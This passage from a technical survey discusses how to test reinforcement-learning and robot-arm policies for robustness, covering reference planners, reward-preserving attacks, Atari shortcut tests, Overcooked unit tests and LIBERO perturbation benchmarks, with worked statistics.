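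The reference can be a person who attempts the task, or at least judges from the changed scene whether a robot could still do it. It can also be a second policy, perhaps one trained on the changed conditions, or a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal, often with information that the policy lacks.

A planner with full information might steer a robot down a pitch-dark corridor because it has the positions of the walls. This proves that a route exists, but a policy that sees only through a camera could not follow it. A planner's success is therefore better evidence that a probe can be passed when the probe changes the dynamics than when it hides information. A policy trained on the changed conditions has a different advantage, since it has had time to adapt. Its success proves that a policy can learn the changed task, but not that one policy could handle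 both the original and changed tasks without warning.

*ProbeAgent* (2026), a method for testing AI agents that follow instructions, defines a probe as an environment, an instruction, a checker that returns pass or fail, and a reference solution. The tester validates the probe before the agent attempts it.

### Separating policy errors from impossible tasks

Differential testing is a technique from software engineering in which testers run the same input through two independent systems and compare the outputs. AIProbe uses it to work out whether the agent or the environment caused a failure:

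1. It generates environments within the declared ranges and, for each one, tasks with a start state and a goal state.
2. It gives each task to a planner that can take the same actions as the agent but knows nothing of the agent's policy or reward. The planner tries out action sequences in the simulator and backs up when one leads to a crash or another forbidden state.
3. It runs the agent on the tasks that the planner solved.
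4. If the agent fails one of them, AIProbe records an agent error. If no safe plan exists, it records an environment error.

A planner can also run out of time, and the tester should then record the case as undecided. To see how to count such cases, suppose that testers run the delivery robot's policy and a reference policy on the same 100 probe cases.

| | Reference succeeds | Reference fails | Total |
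|---|---|---|---|
| Policy succeeds | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Policy fails | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The policy fails 40 cases. The reference solves 25 of them, so those 25 are proven policy failures. The other 15 are undecided. The reference's failure on them doesn't prove they are impossible, because it also fails 8 cases that the policy solves.

At least 85 cases are solvable, because the policy solved 60 and the reference solved 25 others. If all the undecided cases are impossible, the policy failed 25 of 85 solvable cases, or 29%. If all of them are solvable, it failed 40 of 100. The testers can report a failure rate of 29% to 40% on solvable cases, and a better reference would narrow the range. If a planner solved 9 of the undecided cases and an exhaustive search proved the other 6 impossible, the rate would be 34 of 94, or 36%. When chance affects the outcome, each case also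 needs several runs, since a reference can succeed once by luck.

Raw failure counts can mislead, as AIProbe's results on a simple grid world called Lava show. The agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava. It used a model of the grid to plan its route and was not trained by reinforcement learning. It failed an average of 6,815 of 10,000 tasks, and every task it failed was impossible. Lava could cover anywhere from none of the grid to all of it, so many grids had no safe route. When Mehta and colleagues removed lava from the agent's state description, the agent failed about 2,138 tasks that a separate planner could solve.

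It was much harder to determine which tasks were solvable in Flappy Bird, a game in which a policy trained with PPO steers a bird between pipes. The planner solved about 1,375 of the 10,000 tasks, labelled about 933 impossible, and timed out on some 7,700. The policy failed 268 of the solved tasks, or roughly a fifth. Even the "impossible" label is uncertain. In a comparison with a limit of half an hour per task, AIProbe's search labelled 817 tasks impossible, while a plain breadth-first search, which works through all action sequences in order of length, confirmed only 20. AIProbe samples action sequences and stops at a maximum depth, so its failure to find a plan does not prove that none exists.

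On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, the policy failed 7,880 of 10,000 tasks. The researchers could not tell how many of those failures a better policy could have avoided, because the planner used to check this needs a deterministic simulator, and BipedalWalker's physics engine is not deterministic.

Where a planner is too slow, a second policy can take its place. The method in *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026), called Delta, first searches for starting states that make the policy under test crash or fail, and records every run. It then trains a challenger policy on those recordings alone, with no further practice in the simulator. Finally, it runs both policies from the same starting states and flags each one from which

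$$R_{\text{challenger}} > R_{\text{policy}} + \delta,$$

where $R$ is the return and $\delta$ is a margin that the tester chooses. On five simulated control tasks, with policies trained by reinforcement learning, Delta flagged an average of 2,518 cases per task.

That number is less alarming than it sounds because He and colleagues set $\delta$ to zero throughout, so any advantage counted, however small. In one task, a car loses a point for every step it takes to climb a hill, so a policy could be flagged for arriving a single step later than the challenger. Two equally good policies would each beat the other from many starting states. A better robustness test would count only the starting states from which the challenger meets the success criterion and the policy does not.

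He and colleagues also argue that a policy must be close to optimal if its challenger cannot beat it. This claim is too strong, because the challenger learned only from the policy's own runs and may share its weaknesses. A group of reference policies is less likely to share one weakness. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a set of policies to select test cases by a difficulty score, so developers can reuse the suite on policies outside the set.

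### Attacks that leave enough reward within reach

An adversary trained to do as much damage as possible will often make the task impossible if its budget allows. A smaller budget does not always solve this, because the same disturbance can be harmless in one place and prevent success in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an attacker can hide almost everything the agent observes, and the agent can still recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing virtually impossible, even for an agent with unlimited training. Doorways pose the same problem for the delivery robot.

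Their solution is to limit the harm an attack can do at each point. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected return that any policy could earn after taking action $a$ in state $s$ without an attack. Let $Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ be the highest that any policy could earn against the strongest attacker within the budget, and $Q^*_{\xi}(s,a)$ the highest against a particular attack $\xi$. The attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving in that state and for that action if

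$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ requires the attack to leave the full return achievable, while $\alpha = 0$ allows the strongest attack. The condition concerns the return that the best policy could still achieve, so the policy under test may achieve far less, and the tester is looking for that difference.

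Suppose the best policy gets a return of 30 on a delivery, and the strongest attacker can always force a collision and a return of −90. With $\alpha = 0.6$, some policy must still be able to achieve an expected return of at least $-90 + 0.6 \times 120 = -18$ under the attack. If 30 and −90 are the only possible outcomes, a policy with an expected return of −18 succeeds 60% of the time. A tester whose pass mark is a 90% success rate would therefore need $\alpha$ to be at least 0.9.

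For most real tasks, nobody knows the best policy under attack, so Schott and colleagues use a reference policy instead. They train a network to estimate that policy's return under attacks of different sizes. The attacker checks 40 candidate sizes and finds the largest one that keeps the estimate above the threshold. This method makes impossible attacks less likely but does not exclude them. The reference policy earns less than the best possible policy, which lowers the threshold and allows some attacks that the exact definition would rule out.

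The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and attacked only the policy's observations. Lower values of $\alpha$ led to larger attacks and lower returns, as intended. The method is mainly meant for training. Policies fine-tuned with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 were the most robust across the range of attack sizes, and the one with $\alpha = 0.6$ had higher returns under every attack size tested than policies trained against attacks of random size. A tester who borrows the method should choose a reference other than the policy under test. Otherwise the attack would shrink whenever that policy was about to lose too much return, hiding the weakness the tester was looking for.

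### Making the task easier

If a policy fails after its task is made easier, it probably relied on something that the change removed. Added difficulty cannot explain the failure, though it might if the change had made the task harder.

The Atari game Pong is the best-known case. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) changed the game so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again only once the player has hit it. This makes the player's job no harder, yet the average score of a PPO policy trained on the original game fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21. The policy had been using the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was. Importance maps, which highlight the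 parts of the screen that influence a policy, highlighted the ball as well as both paddles, so they did not reveal the shortcut.

Delfosse and colleagues compared the original policies with policies trained directly on the changed games and with at least three human players per game. These are the average scores for five of the changes:

| Game and change | Original PPO policy: before → after | PPO trained on the changed game | Humans: before → after |
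|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its return | 16.0 → −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Boxing: player has one arm | 90.9 → 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Freeway: all cars one colour | 31.4 → 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 → 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 → 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

A tester who used only human players or only retrained policies as a reference would have misjudged several of these games. The humans played Pong so badly that their scores cannot show whether the changed version is winnable, but the retrained policy wins it easily. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the retrained policies never scored, and only the human results show that the games are playable.

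Kangaroo also shows that removing enemies can remove a source of points. The player can score by punching monkeys or by climbing to rescue a young kangaroo, and the first option disappears with the monkeys. The drop to zero suggests that the policy never learned to make the climb, which is a real gap in its skill but a different fault from relying on the wrong paddle.

A larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), covered 17 games and 32 variations. The researchers tested six types of policy that play from the screen image (DQN, MDQN, C51, i-DQN, PPO and IMPALA) and several that receive information about the objects on the screen. All trained only on the original games, most for 200 million frames. Each type played 30 episodes of every version, although C51 policies were available for only 12 games. Because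 the games' source code is not public, the researchers created the variations by overwriting values in each game's memory while it ran.

They recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation each, to check that the variations were no harder than the original games. The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes as a test and its variation for another 15. Average scores rose from the test to the variation in 13 of the 15 games.

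The policies mostly did much worse. The researchers measured the change in score after subtracting the score of random play, which avoids the trouble that negative scores cause for ratios:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{\left|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}\right|}.$$

Here $M$ is the policy's score and $R$ is the score of random play. If random play scores about −20 in both versions of Pong, DQN's fall from 19 to −15 is a loss of 87%, and IMPALA's fall from 9 to 6 is a loss of 10%. IMPALA was the most robust of the six overall, but it lost more than 50% on 10 of the 15 games. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, stopping all the cars cut DQN's score from 27 to 0 and i-DQN's from 33 to 0, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35.

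Human scores fell in two games, so those variations are weaker evidence of shortcuts. In the BankHeist variation, police cars chase the player constantly, but each robbery is worth more. All five types of policy tested on it scored zero, while human scores fell only slightly, so the game was still playable but not easier. The MsPacman variation has a different maze, and human scores fell clearly, though less than those of any policy. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had learned routes that did not work in the new maze. In the 2024 study, a PPO policy trained on a changed maze scored 2,228, close to the original policy's 2,312 on the standard maze, so a new maze does not necessarily make the game harder.

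Some policies improved, such as DQN in StarGunner, whose score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when the flying enemies stopped moving. Policies that received object information coped well with changes of colour, as expected, but most still did much worse when the gameplay changed. The best of them were SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

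In the human study, everyone played the variation after half an hour on the original, so some of the improvement may come from practice. This weakens the claim that the variations are easier more than the claim that they are solvable, since people who score well after practice have still shown that the game is playable.

An overlapping group of researchers has since rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so testers can now change parts of a game that they couldn't before, such as the ladder positions in Kangaroo. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) tested PPO policies on modified versions of 15 of these games and again found mostly lower scores, with rare improvements.

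### Hand-written tests for edge cases

Some tasks have no obvious easier version, and an adversary can make them impossible too easily. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve soup together, an adversary controlling one player could block every delivery by standing at the serving counter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) instead used unit tests, an idea from software engineering. A unit test checks one small piece of behaviour in a situation where the right answer is known.

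The researchers first listed unusual situations that a good player should handle, then turned each into a concrete starting position with a clear correct response and a time limit. Finally, they looked for more cases by watching trained policies play and by playing against those policies' habits. They discarded any case where the correct response was open to dispute.

Some of the tests concern the state of the kitchen. The policy might start out holding the wrong object, and passes if it puts the object down on a counter. Others concern the partner, who may keep trying to walk through the spot where the policy is standing, and the policy should move. In the last group, the partner stands still or acts at random, and the policy has to detect this over time and take over the partner's work. Small details such as the position of an object on a counter can change what a learned policy does, so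 each test has several versions. The researchers ran 50 rollouts to score each test.

A hand-designed planning program, run on the tests to check that they were solvable, passed 86% of the tests of kitchen states, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of those meant to require memory. None of the policies trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. The planner's scores show that most of the tests can be passed, but the averages don't identify the tests it failed, which may or may not be solvable. Its 75% on the memory tests is surprising because it has almost no memory, and many of those tests may not need much.

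The tests also ranked training methods differently from average reward. Knott and colleagues trained some policies from "diverse starts", starting each practice game from a position reached in a game between two people. This raised scores on nearly every group of tests, while the average reward with a range of simulated partners stayed flat or fell. Training with a mixture of two kinds of simulated partner, instead of only partners that imitated people, raised average reward but left the test scores about the same. Average reward probably rose because it was measured with a mixture of the same two kinds.

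## Running a fixed set of perturbations and reading the pattern of failures

Once the tester has a list of solvable probes, they run each one at set strengths on the policy under test, which gives a success rate for each kind of change at each strength. The average of these rates gives a quick comparison between policies, but the individual rates are more useful for working out what is wrong with a particular policy.

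### One change at a time

Suppose that the tester wants to know how the delivery robot copes with delayed commands. A fair test has four steps:

1. List 100 starting situations, each with an office, a starting position and a random seed (the number that determines the simulator's chance events).
2. Run the policy from all 100 under nominal conditions.
3. Run it from the same 100 with every command 100 milliseconds late, then 200, then 300, and change nothing else.
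4. Judge every rollout by the original success criterion.

The tester then repeats steps 3 and 4 for dim lighting, wet floors and every other change on the list.

Chen and colleagues followed this procedure with seven policies for simulated robot arms. They ran each policy on 40 LIBERO tasks with five seeds per task, then repeated those 200 rollouts under 22 perturbations, each at three strengths. That makes 13,400 rollouts per policy and 93,800 in all. They scored every rollout with LIBERO's own success check.

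Matching the starting situations ensures that the perturbed rollouts are not harder for some unrelated reason. It gives less control over a change made partway through, because the robot may reach that moment by different routes in the two runs. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, solve this by replaying actions. They record an undisturbed rollout, return to the same starting state, and replay the recorded actions until the gripper comes within 18 cm of a chosen object. They then make one change, such as moving the object, and let the policy choose its own actions from there.

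Pairs of rollouts also let the tester count which cases the policy lost. These are the results for a policy called MolmoAct2 on 8,000 pairs:

| | Succeeds with the change | Fails with the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without it | 5,091 | 1,336 | 6,427 |
| Fails without it | 264 | 1,309 | 1,573 |
| Total | 5,355 | 2,645 | 8,000 |

Success falls from 80.3% to 66.9%, a gap of 13.4 percentage points. The policy lost 1,336 of the cases it had solved, or 20.8%, but 264 new successes offset part of that loss. Another policy, SmolVLA, has the smallest gap of the fourteen that Zhang and colleagues tested, at 11.0 points, but it also has the lowest success rate without perturbations (26.1%) and lost 56.1% of the cases it had solved.

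The average success rate can stay almost the same even when the outcomes of many individual cases change. In a separate experiment with 1,000 camera shifts, the policy HiMem-WAM succeeded in 72.5% of cases without the shift and 72.6% with it. The shift made it fail in 66 cases where it had succeeded and succeed in 67 where it had failed.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

The benchmark by Gu and colleagues applies this kind of test to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The tester picks a task, one or more disruptors, and how often they act. A disruptor might add wind, alter gravity or lengthen a robot's torso.

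The benchmark has two main settings. In the first, the disruptor acts only during the test, which shows how a finished policy copes with disruptions it never trained on. In the second, the disruptor also acts during training, which shows whether an algorithm can learn to cope with them. In the simulated cancer treatments described earlier, for example, errors in the blood readings did far more harm to the policy that had trained without them.

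Gu and colleagues compared standard algorithms such as PPO with algorithms designed for robustness, including one that trains against a learned adversary. They report significant deficiencies in all of them, so a tester can't assume that a policy is robust just because its training algorithm was designed for robustness.

Most other results from large fixed suites come from robot arms whose policies learned by imitation. Across the four arm suites discussed here, the papers identify only one policy, RIPT-VLA, as trained by reinforcement learning. According to *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), its training starts from OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that learned from demonstrations. The policy then attempts a task several times from the same starting situation and receives a reward only for success. If the attempts all succeed or all fail, the algorithm discards them because they don't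 show which actions were better. PPO uses the remaining attempts to make successful actions more likely.

Comparing RIPT-VLA with OpenVLA-OFT gives some idea of what the reinforcement learning changed:

| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues: nominal | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| New camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 36.7% |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5% | 80.1% |
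| New lighting | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| New background | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Blurred or foggy images | 76.7% | 73.8% |
| Extra or moved objects | 77.1% | 76.5% |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0*: nominal | 97.1% | 87.9% |
| Static shifts | 58.9% | 54.8% |
| Runtime interventions | 64.6% | 60.1% |

In the tests by Fei and colleagues, the policies before and after reinforcement learning never differ by more than three points. Reinforcement learning neither fixed the original policy's weaknesses nor added noticeable new ones. This would be expected if the policy practiced only under nominal conditions, because the reward then carried no information about moved cameras or new starting poses.

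The second benchmark is harder to interpret because RIPT-VLA starts 9.2 points lower. Its shortfall is concentrated in two tasks from one LIBERO suite. When the testers changed only the table's texture, RIPT-VLA succeeded in 61.7% of rollouts on those two tasks, against 88.3% for OpenVLA-OFT. The other six tasks come from three suites, and the two policies were within four points of each other in each. The benchmark has only eight evaluation tasks, so poor results on one or two of them lower every average. Results from one policy also can't support a general conclusion about reinforcement learning.

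### What the robot-arm suites found

All four suites build on LIBERO, and their policies control the arm from camera images and a written instruction. Every policy in every suite did worse on average when conditions changed.

| Suite | Policies | Changes | Success without them | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | 10 | 7 kinds, fixed before the start | 76.5–97.6% | 15.6–69.6% |
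| Chen and colleagues | 7 | 22 kinds at three strengths | 79.0–97.0% | 39.7–62.7% |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, static | 17 | 22 kinds | 63.8–98.5% | 33.9–71.2% |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, runtime | 17 | 20 kinds | 63.8–98.5% | 35.3–81.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 8 kinds, made partway through | 26.1–80.3% | 15.0–66.9% |

The rows do not show which suite is hardest. Fei and colleagues left out test cases that all or most of their baseline policies solved, which lowers the scores. Zhang and colleagues took their cases from two earlier suites, including the one by Fei and colleagues, so even their unchanged rollouts contain some unusual conditions.

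Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose reduced success the most in the tests by Fei and colleagues. A new viewpoint cut the success rate of a policy called UniVLA from 95.2% to 4.3%. The size of the drop depends heavily on whether the policy has a second camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the gripper and keeps its usual view when the outside camera shifts. With a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of rollouts from new viewpoints. A version trained without one succeeded in 16.8%, although its success rate under nominal conditions was almost as high as that of the version with the wrist camera.

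### Severity curves

A severity curve plots success against the strength of one perturbation. It distinguishes a policy that gets gradually worse from one that fails as soon as the change appears. The table gives success rates that Chen and colleagues measured at mild, medium and strong settings for three policies:

| Perturbation | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ | TBD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 97.0 | 95.5 |
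| Motion blur over 5, 9 or 15 pixels | 56.0 → 26.5 → 2.0 | 65.0 → 34.5 → 0.5 | 65.5 → 66.5 → 64.5 |
| Commands 1, 3 or 5 steps late | 59.0 → 44.0 → 14.5 | 72.5 → 63.5 → 35.0 | 65.0 → 55.0 → 42.5 |
| Missing readings of the arm's own position | 61.0 → 33.5 → 6.5 | 69.5 → 72.5 → 70.5 | 68.0 → 39.5 → 0.5 |
| 1, 2 or 3 irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 0.5 → 0.5 → 0.0 | 69.0 → 68.5 → 71.0 | 67.0 → 64.0 → 60.5 |

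Longer delays hurt all three policies. Strong motion blur ruins the performance of two of them, while the third drops at first but barely gets worse as the blur increases. A single irrelevant clause is enough to make OpenVLA-OFT fail, so a developer would learn nothing more by testing it with longer instructions. Each figure comes from 200 rollouts, so one rollout changes it by half a percentage point, and small rises and falls may be due to chance.

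The curve for missing readings is hard to interpret because two things change along it. At the mild setting, 10% of readings go missing and the previous value replaces them. At the medium setting, half go missing and zeros replace them, giving the policy a false position for the arm. The steep falls for OpenVLA-OFT and TBD-VLA could come from the larger number of missing readings, the zeros, or both.

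The losses at the mild settings are also suspiciously large. Saving the camera images as JPEG files at quality 90, which few people would notice, cut $\pi_{0.5}$'s success from 97.0% to 74.5%. Faint image noise cut it to 74.0%, as did a slight change in lighting. The other policies show similar drops. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 75.5% of the time with one object added to the table but 93.0% with five, which makes little sense if the objects caused the loss. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, by contrast, degrading the images lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s success by less than two percentage points, although the tasks and the strength of the change were different.

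One possible explanation is that the perturbation software also disturbs the policy in some other way. A tester can check this by running the software with the strength set to zero and seeing whether nominal success changes. Chen and colleagues report no such check. If the software lowers every policy's success rate by around 20 points, the overall robustness gaps they report are too large. The steep part of the blur curve would still show sensitivity to blur, because a fixed loss cannot explain a fall from 65.0% to 0.5% as the blur increases.

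Fei and colleagues also plot success against difficulty, but they ran four policies on every test case and set its difficulty level by how many succeeded, not by the strength of the change. Level 1 contains the cases that all four solved, and level 5 those that none solved, so the curves for these policies must start at 100% and end at zero. For other policies, the levels show whether the same cases are hard for them too.

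### Profiles by type of change

An average can make a policy that fails almost completely under one perturbation look moderately weak under all of them. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate averages 45.4% across four kinds of change to the instruction. It succeeds in about 60% of rollouts when the instruction has typing errors, different wording or missing details. When irrelevant clauses are added, it succeeds in only 2 of 600 rollouts, which is 0.4% of its nominal success rate. The developers should look first at how the policy processes longer instructions, which they couldn't tell from the average alone.

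The name of a perturbation can be misleading too. Fei and colleagues also added irrelevant text to some instructions, such as "before turning on the burner" in front of a request to push a plate. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 81.5% of their rollouts with reworded instructions, which include these. The exact wording or format of the extra text evidently matters, so reports should include examples.

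Profiles also explain why policies change rank. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, FastWAM has higher nominal success than $\pi_{0.5}$ (97.8% versus 93.3%) but lower success under static shifts (55.9% versus 66.7%) and runtime interventions (70.1% versus 73.8%). Much of its loss under static shifts comes from changes to the camera and its images, where it succeeds in 5.2% of rollouts. MolmoAct2 leads under static shifts with 71.2% and LingBot-VA leads under runtime interventions with 81.8%, so which of the two is more robust depends on the conditions the buyer expects.

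Testing many policies on the same suite can also show that a probe is solvable, because only one of them has to succeed. In two of the benchmark's tasks, where the robot has to put an item in a basket, the testers placed an obstruction near the basket just before the robot let go. LingBot-VA succeeded every time, while the other 16 policies always failed. Without that one policy's success, a tester might reasonably have suspected that the task was impossible and discarded the probe.

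### Changes before the start and changes partway through

A policy's success under a static shift does not predict its success when a similar change happens during the rollout. LingBot-VA succeeds in 56.7% of rollouts when the target location for the object is changed before the rollout begins, but in only 29.2% when the location moves after the policy has picked up the object. The order reverses for camera changes, where it succeeds in 6.3% of rollouts with a static shift and 60.8% when the change happens partway through.

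The perturbations in these comparisons differ in more than timing. For example, some of the camera changes made during a rollout are temporary, while the static ones last throughout. Zhang and colleagues separated timing from other differences better by making the same lasting camera shift either before the policy's first image or when the gripper neared the object. They used the same 1,000 cases for each policy.

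| Policy | No shift | Shift before the start | Shift partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three policies did better with the later shift, probably because they had already made progress by then with the view they were used to. X-VLA's main problem is the new view itself, since it can hardly do the task even when it starts with that view. With the shift reduced to a quarter of its size, X-VLA's success rose to 36.0% with the early shift and 51.7% with the late one.

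A late change can still cause failures. In 84 cases across the three policies, a policy succeeded without the shift and with the early shift but failed with the late one. One possible cause is that these policies plan several actions from each image and may carry out some of them after the scene has changed. In 13 of the 84 cases, however, no actions planned from an earlier image were left when the camera moved. The researchers also varied how many actions four policies carried out between images. At all 18 settings they tried, success was 11.1 to 23.0 points lower with a change than without one.

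### Tests of cause

A suite of perturbations shows which changes hurt a policy, but not why. To find the cause, testers can remove or replace one source of information and watch what the policy does. Most of these tests do not prove that a policy has memorised its training runs, although people often interpret the results that way.

**Removing the target.** *LIBERO-Pro2.0* took the target object off the table, and high-scoring policies still reached for the place where it had been and tried to grasp it. Success is impossible in this test, so the evidence comes from how the policy moves. The movement shows that a policy can start the grasp without seeing the object, but not that it ignores an object that is present. Every demonstration presumably contained a target, so the policy would have had no chance to learn what to do without one.

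Moving the object gives better evidence, because a policy that uses its cameras can still succeed. The same researchers saw policies go to the familiar place even when the object was visibly somewhere else. This behavior is far from universal, though. When the target was moved before the start, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 36% of rollouts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73%.

**Replacing the instruction.** Policies also followed nearly the same path when the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless text. Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT's success on one LIBERO suite hardly changed. Success dropped substantially only on the suite with the longest tasks. These results show that a policy does not need the instruction when the scene is enough to identify the task, as it often is in LIBERO. They do not show whether the policy could use the instruction when the scene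 is not enough.

Fei and colleagues tested that directly by asking for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changing the success criterion to match. The success rate fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the rollouts they examined, the policy went for the original object. This is strong evidence that the policies did not follow the new instruction. It does not show that they had memorised a fixed movement, because a policy could use its cameras to find the soup and still ignore the request for sauce.

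Fei and colleagues go further and conclude that almost all the models ignore instructions. That is hard to reconcile with the two successes in 600 that Chen and colleagues recorded for OpenVLA-OFT after adding irrelevant clauses. If the text had no effect on the policy, adding to it could not have made the policy fail.

When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera image, the success rates of the policies they tested fell to nearly zero, so these policies were using the images rather than replaying a fixed movement. When only the outside camera was blacked out, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts by using the wrist camera.

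A frozen image is a subtler test, because it gives the policy information that was correct a moment ago. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the testers froze the images for about an eighth of a normal rollout. They did this both in undisturbed rollouts and just before making a change. The table gives success rates for three policies when the change was an obstacle in the arm's path:

| Policy | No obstacle, live images | No obstacle, frozen | Obstacle, live images | Obstacle, frozen |
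|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 42.5% | 16.8% | 13.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 93.3% | 85.6% | 21.1% | 41.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 82.5% | 9.0% | 50.0% |

Without an obstacle, freezing the images eliminates more than half of OpenVLA-OFT's successes but lowers $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate by only 7.7 points. Little besides the robot moves in an undisturbed rollout, so a slightly old image still shows where most things are. The small drop therefore does not mean that $\pi_{0.5}$ has memorised the task.

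When an obstacle was present, $\pi_{0.5}$ and Cosmos Policy did much better if their input images did not show it at first. The obstacle therefore cannot have blocked the arm in all the rollouts that failed with live images, and its appearance probably caused some of those failures.

The benchmark combines the four success rates into one number:

$$G = (S_{\text{change, live}} - S_{\text{change, frozen}}) - (S_{\text{no change, live}} - S_{\text{no change, frozen}}).$$

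A negative $G$ means that live images help less after the change than in an undisturbed rollout. When a policy almost always fails after the change, a negative value is easy to misread as showing that live images hurt. After the target moves, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 5.4% of rollouts with live images and in none with frozen ones. Live images still help by 5.4 points, but $G$ is −46.1 points because they help by 51.5 points when nothing has moved. Reporting all four success rates, for live and frozen images with and without the change, avoids the confusion.

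Testers can also check a suspected cause of failure by undoing part of a change and seeing whether success returns. Zhang and colleagues added a step that cleaned up noisy images before X-VLA received them. On 300 cases, noise had cut success from 66.7% to 40.7%, and cleaning every image raised it to 47.3%. Noise therefore caused at least some of the failures, and it may have caused the rest, since the cleaning was imperfect.

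### Combined changes

Testing one change at a time makes failures easier to explain, but a real building can have dim lighting and slow commands on the same day. If two changes act independently, each multiplies the success rate by a fixed factor, and the success rate with both should be

$$S_{AB} = \frac{S_A \, S_B}{S_0}.$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts under nominal conditions, 60% with a delay and 75% in dim light. With both changes, it should succeed in 50%. A lower figure means the combination causes extra failures.

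Fei and colleagues use a covariance that is negative when a policy succeeds less often under two changes together than it would if their effects were independent. They ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of six changes and each pair of them, and the policy consistently did worse under the pairs than independence predicts. A developer who multiplied its success rates under single changes would therefore overestimate its success rate under two at once.

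*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports larger losses, but some of them may come from the test itself. One change alters the shapes of an object and its container so that they fit together differently, and another changes the object's colour. Five policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of rollouts with the first change, 87% to 99% with the second, and 9.2% to 12.9% with both.

A policy that always solved one of the eight tasks and never solved the others would score 12.5%. All five policies score close to that, even though they differ in design and in how they respond to other changes. A new colour should not affect whether an object fits, so the combined scene may be faulty or impossible in most of the tasks. Running a reference policy or a planner on those tasks could show whether it is. The researchers checked the single changes in six rounds of human review, but a combination of two valid changes needs its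 own check.

### Training on the probes

Developers often respond to a poor result by adding the failed conditions to the training data. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations under changed conditions and used them to train OpenVLA-OFT further. On their own test suite, the overall success rate rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and the success rate from new camera viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%.

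The training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by only 5 degrees, so the policy had been trained on views very close to those in the test. The new data did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success with new starting poses also rose, but only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

The improvement did not carry over to another suite. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests this retrained policy, which it calls OpenVLA-OFT+, and a comparable version trained only on the original LIBERO data. Under static shifts, the retrained policy succeeds in 59.2% of rollouts and the comparable version in 59.3%. Under runtime interventions, the figures are 63.8% and 64.3%.

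Even the gain from camera training disappeared in the second suite. With fixed camera shifts, the retrained policy averages 9.6% and the other version 13.8%. The extra training may have helped when something partly hid the target, where the retrained policy averages 81% and the other version 74%. The second suite could use larger camera shifts or shift different cameras, so the first gain may still have some value. But the comparison shows that a score above 90% for "camera robustness" can apply to a narrow set of camera positions.

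In a second experiment, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained $\pi_{0.5}$ further on 800 demonstrations with changes and 800 without, then tested it under the same kinds of change on tasks that had appeared only in the unchanged demonstrations. Average success over five kinds of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from trials with obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Success under camera shifts rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

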